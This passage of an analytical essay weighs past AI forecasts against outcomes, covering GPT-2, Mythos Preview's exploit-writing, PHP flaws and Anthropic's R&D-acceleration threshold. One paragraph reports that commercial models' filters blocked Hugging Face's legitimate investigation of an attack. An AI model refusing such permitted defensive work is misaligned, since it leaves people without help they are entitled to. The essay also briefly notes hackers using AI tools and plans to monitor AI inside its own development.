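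Forecasters could have avoided some of these errors by extending recent trends, as the simple rule in the 2022 tournament did. Extending trends would not have been enough in 2026, when the leading models exceeded the cyber trends as well.

### Was ability underestimated and harm overestimated?

Models beat the forecasts on mathematics and virology questions, but their effects on propaganda and on novices' laboratory work fell short of them. One forecaster saw the same pattern in *Grading my 2024 AI predictions*. Abilities rose quickly, while effects on the world, especially protests, arrived more slowly. AI Digest's respondents expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 percent did.

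Revenue is the clearest exception to the slow pace of change outside the laboratory. The same respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Companies can buy a useful model in an afternoon, whereas a propagandist still needs an audience and a novice still has to keep cells alive for weeks. Forecasts of harm seem to go wrong when they ignore these remaining steps, which suggests that forecasters should ask how much work a new ability leaves for the person misusing it. Exploits may leave very little, since a program can run an attack as soon as a model has written it. The record on propaganda and laboratory work is therefore weak evidence that harm from exploits will also be slow.

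There is little direct evidence on how well people forecast dangerous capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of the LEAP panel from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and participants most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Nobody can score this forecast for a long time unless such an event happens early, in which case the forecasters will again appear to have underestimated the risk.

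The panel's forecast of cybercrime can be checked sooner. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly through 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. If losses keep growing at their average rate since 2022, they will reach about $27 billion, between the two forecasts. Many panelists expected future losses to come mainly from deception, such as faked voices and personalized messages, so even a much higher total would not show that criminals were using models to write exploits.

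## What past errors imply for warnings about future models

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated language models, and people draw different lessons from this. Some argue that warnings that came to little, such as the one about GPT-2, are a reason to distrust new ones. Others point to abilities that arrived years earlier than forecast and want governments and companies to act sooner. A more cautious group trusts neither kind of forecast and prefers to test each model directly, with a wide margin for error.

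### What one false alarm should cost

The first argument for distrusting these warnings is that people who gain from alarming claims and lose nothing when the claims prove wrong have little reason to be careful. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's research director when it held back GPT-2, and he was running Anthropic when it held back Mythos Preview. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* recalls that he insisted in 2019 that the world needed time to prepare, and that far more powerful models then came out without disaster. It adds that Anthropic built Mythos Preview, ran the tests itself and stood to benefit if people thought the model brilliant.

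Failed warnings about technology also have a longer history. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* draws on careers spent in large part separating real environmental risks from predictions of apocalypse, and concludes that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. It claims no expertise in AI and accepts that AI can do terrible damage in the wrong hands. It recommends examining each step by which the harm would occur.

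Bayes' rule shows how much trust a false alarm should cost. Suppose that reliable warners give false alarms 20 percent of the time and unreliable ones 80 percent, and that a new warner has an even chance of being either. After one false alarm,

P(reliable | false alarm) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

After one false alarm, the chance that the warner is reliable falls from 50 to 20 percent, and a second false alarm would cut it to about 6 percent. The chance that the next warning is true falls less, from 50 to 32 percent after one false alarm, because even unreliable warners are sometimes right.

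How much a false alarm should lower our trust in a warner depends on how often good warners give false alarms, which may be very often. A doctor who orders a scan for every patient with a one-in-ten chance of cancer will find nothing nine times out of ten, and is still a good doctor. If 70 percent of a reliable warner's warnings are false alarms, and 80 percent of an unreliable one's, then a single false alarm lowers the chance that a warner is reliable only from 50 to 47 percent.

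In *AI #194*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if AI doesn't transform the world in 2027, some people will say this discredits everyone who thought it might. He thinks such forecasters should lose some credibility, about as much as Nate Silver would have lost in 2016 if Hillary Clinton had won. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others were 99 percent sure of Clinton. If a reader had equally trusted one forecaster who gave Trump a 30 percent chance and another who gave him 1 percent, a Clinton victory would have lowered the reader's trust in the first forecaster from 50 to 41 percent, while Trump's victory would have raised it to 97 percent.

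OpenAI said in 2019 that it was unsure about its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, so it should lose less credibility than someone who had been certain. But it gave no probability, so nobody can work out how much less. It was right that models would improve and wrong mainly about how soon people would misuse them. That record is a reason to doubt the same people when they warn of imminent harm, but hardly when they predict a more capable model. Anyone who trusts them less because of GPT-2 should also trust less the many experts who expected AI to take decades to solve problems it solved in 2026.

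### Evidence that outweighs the record

A forecaster's record matters most when there is no other evidence, and can make almost no difference once there is strong evidence for a warning. Suppose a past false alarm lowers the chance that a new warning is true to 32 percent, and the forecaster then produces working exploits. If such evidence would turn up 90 percent of the time when the warning is true and 2 percent of the time when it is false, the chance rises to 95 percent. Without the earlier false alarm, it would have risen to 98 percent.

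The 2 percent figure is realistic only if outsiders can check the evidence. Most of what the public first learned about Mythos Preview came from Anthropic, including the results of the Firefox test. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* finds the company's case credible but suggests other reasons for restricting the model. Anthropic probably lacked the computing power to offer the model widely and may have wanted to keep rivals from learning from it. If a company would publish equally impressive results 30 percent of the time when there was little danger, the same evidence would raise the chance only from 32 percent to 59 percent.

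Arguments about Anthropic's motives don't settle much, because an honest company and a cynical one might have acted the same way. Mint's *The Frankenstein problem is old hat* takes the revenue the company gave up as a sign of sincerity, but also notes that the announcement brought it publicity that money can't buy while it was reportedly trying to raise $30 billion.

The software flaws the model found are much better evidence. In *Claude Mythos #2*, Mowshowitz points out that a model can't have memorized a flaw nobody knew about, and that a decades-old flaw is one people missed for decades. He challenged doubters to find equally severe new flaws with other models, on a similar budget and schedule. Large software companies joined Anthropic's effort to repair the flaws, including Google, which had no obvious reason to promote a competitor. In May, results from the university-led ExploitBench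 and ExploitGym confirmed that the model was unusually good at writing exploits.

Nobody can produce an exploit written by a model that doesn't exist yet, so the false-alarm argument is strongest against long-range warnings. *Anticipatory AI Ethics* argues that people can still think ahead about AI, despite the objection that this rests on shaky predictions, if they are humble and keep to futures they can understand reasonably well from today's AI and society. A warning in early 2026 that models would soon exploit the kind of flaws Opus 4.6 was already finding would probably have met this standard, while a warning in 2019 that GPT-2's prose would lead to exploits would not.

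### When early action pays

In Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity*, Noah Smith argues for acting earlier because experts are repeatedly astonished by how fast AI masters their fields. In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and AI proved it weeks later. Smith thinks biologists may be underestimating AI's speed in the same way. Nobody can patch the human body like software, and other defenses against engineered diseases will take a long time to build, so he wants people to plan for what AI will be able to do when those defenses are ready rather than what it can do today.

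Suppose experts expect a dangerous ability in eight years, and defenses against it take five years to build. If experts' estimates are typically twice as long as the actual wait, the ability would arrive in four years, one year before the defenses. How much to shorten the estimates is uncertain, because people notice the abilities that came early more than the ones that are still missing.

A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than C / L. The figures in the table are invented.

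| Precaution | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting a model that nobody else can build | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |
| Restricting a model that others will soon copy | $100 million | $2 billion | 5% |
| The same, when users also lose $900 million in benefits | $1 billion | $2 billion | 50% |

Past underestimates matter only if correcting for them changes the decision. Suppose a reader is considering restrictions on three models, and forecasters put the probability of a dangerous capability at 3 percent. Doubling that to 6 percent would justify restricting the model that others will soon copy. It would not change the other two decisions, because one restriction was already worthwhile at 3 percent and the other is still far from worthwhile at 6 percent.

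People who want earlier action tend to leave out the benefits that would be lost to delay. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, worries in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that fear of AI systems that improve AI will lead to bans on progress in crucial fields such as biomedicine, though he supports laws to keep people in control of AI development. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj quotes the software company Hugging Face, which tried to use leading commercial models to investigate an AI-driven attack on its systems. The models' filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

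Acting early can make things worse. According to henryaj, people who took the dangers of AI seriously before almost anyone else helped bring those dangers closer. Amodei and Paul Christiano helped invent a way of training models from human feedback. They meant it as a safety technique, and it made chatbots useful. Others worked out how reliably models improve as they get larger, which made investing in them less risky. Henryaj concedes that all this might have happened anyway. But a precaution that increases the expected loss isn't worth taking however likely the danger is, so showing that people have underestimated progress doesn't show which precaution to take.

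### When people stop listening

The rule treats each decision separately, but people remember earlier alarms. Someone who warns about every 1 percent risk will be wrong 99 times for each time they are right. If a tenth of the remaining audience stops listening after each false alarm, about 3 people in 100,000 will still be listening after 99 false alarms. Someone who waits until the risk is 20 percent gives four false alarms for each true one, and 66 percent of the audience will still be listening after those four.

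The one-tenth figure is invented, and people may be more patient when whoever warns them explains the odds. Still, besides the work it sets off, a public alarm leaves people with less attention for later ones. Quiet preparation doesn't have this problem. A hospital can test its backups or hire someone to install software updates because of a small risk, and nobody will feel misled if no attack comes.

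This kind of preparation is also useful no matter when the danger arrives. Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs AI to stay manageable beyond 2027 or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

### Ability without the expected harm

A warning about a model's ability can be right even if the expected harm doesn't follow. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored most of the expert virologists who took a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Yet in the trial of novices described earlier (Hong et al., *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026), help from models of that period made no significant difference. Multiplying the test score by the damage an epidemic can do would have greatly overestimated the danger from novices at that time.

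Attackers needed to do far less to exploit the PHP flaws of October 2026. An estimated 70 percent of websites use PHP, a programming language. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* reports that PHP's developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October, after researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were repaired. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their own sites. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

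The successful attacks on the decoys show that the flaws could be exploited, so the lack of mass exploitation in those five days needs another explanation. The alarm may have led website owners to install the fixes quickly. Attackers may have been slow, or careful enough to go unnoticed. We can't tell from the evidence which explanation is right, so the small amount of damage isn't enough reason to call the episode a false alarm. The precautions also did some harm by keeping people from reaching the sites.

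A period without attacks is weak evidence of safety. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that he would bet against biological attacks happening as soon as they became widely possible, but that he saw a serious risk of a major attack over a few years (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). If the chance of an attack is 1 percent a month, the chance of a year without one is 89 percent, but the chance of at least one in five years is 45 percent.

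Harm can also arrive before the ability people are watching for. Understanding AI mentions two cases reported in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal millions of taxpayer and voter records from the Mexican government, and Amazon said that Russian hackers had used AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls. A security team that waited to prepare until models passed a hard exploit test would have been too late for either attack, though neither report shows how much the AI contributed.

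### Margins between tests

If forecasts err in both directions, a standard correction won't fix them. The alternative is to measure what each model can do and issue a warning well before it reaches the dangerous level. The margin between the warning level and the dangerous level has to allow for the progress models make before the next test and the time people need to put safeguards in place.

Suppose models become dangerous when they can complete attacks that would take an expert 40 hours, and their time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February 2026. Suppose also that a company tests its models every three months and needs six months to prepare safeguards. The last row of the table also allows for a model seven months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI estimated Mythos Preview to be.

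| What the margin covers | Months of progress | Horizon at which to sound the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Time between tests | 3 | 26 hours |
| Time between tests and time to prepare | 9 | 11 hours |
| Both, and a jump like Mythos Preview's | 16 | 4 hours |

An alarm at four hours would go off long before most models were dangerous, so the company would have to put up with many false alarms or use the alarm only to start cheap preparations. A margin based on past trends also still relies on a forecast, and it would be too small if progress later sped up.

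Tests also have to improve as models do. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure as those abilities improve. Anthropic told investors that it may discover some new abilities only after releasing a model, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

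In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but he doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. Results on the Firefox test support his doubt. Opus 4.6 succeeded less than 1 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 72 percent, so an alarm set at 10 percent would have gone off only for Mythos Preview. There was another large jump in the fall, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had written working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same supporting software (quoted in *AI #194*).

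A warning that comes only once a dangerous model exists can still protect the public. Anthropic's own tests came early enough for it to restrict Mythos Preview, but too late to help anyone who needed a year to repair their software, or for a company to improve its security before it had a dangerous model that could be stolen.

### Thresholds based on expected progress

A company can get more warning by acting on what it expects its next models to do. Anthropic has a threshold of this kind, though for AI research rather than attacks on software. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that AI does in its own development.

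In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR read a private version of the report and found it less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the company's numbers that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

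METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. If a company waits until it is sure that its models have crossed the threshold, the warning no longer comes early.

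Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of 2. METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the test scores showed a speed-up of only about 1.4 times after allowing for the unusually large training run behind Mythos. With this much uncertainty, a company that acts unless it can show it is below the threshold will act much sooner than one that waits for proof that it is above.

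On 10 November, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. When Rodriguez wrote, the company had said only that it was evaluating the implications.

Acting on expected progress avoids waiting for a test that may come too late, but forecasts can be wrong. Even close observers had expected less progress than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Daniel Kokotajlo had put the chance of progress accelerating as it did at about 4 percent. Outsiders also can't easily dispute a company's forecast of its own progress, and the company may have commercial reasons to prefer a particular answer.

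Outside review helps only as far as reviewers can share what they saw. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. That may be a good reason, but outsiders still can't weigh the evidence as they could a patched flaw or a working exploit. They have to rely on METR's judgment, and therefore on its record.
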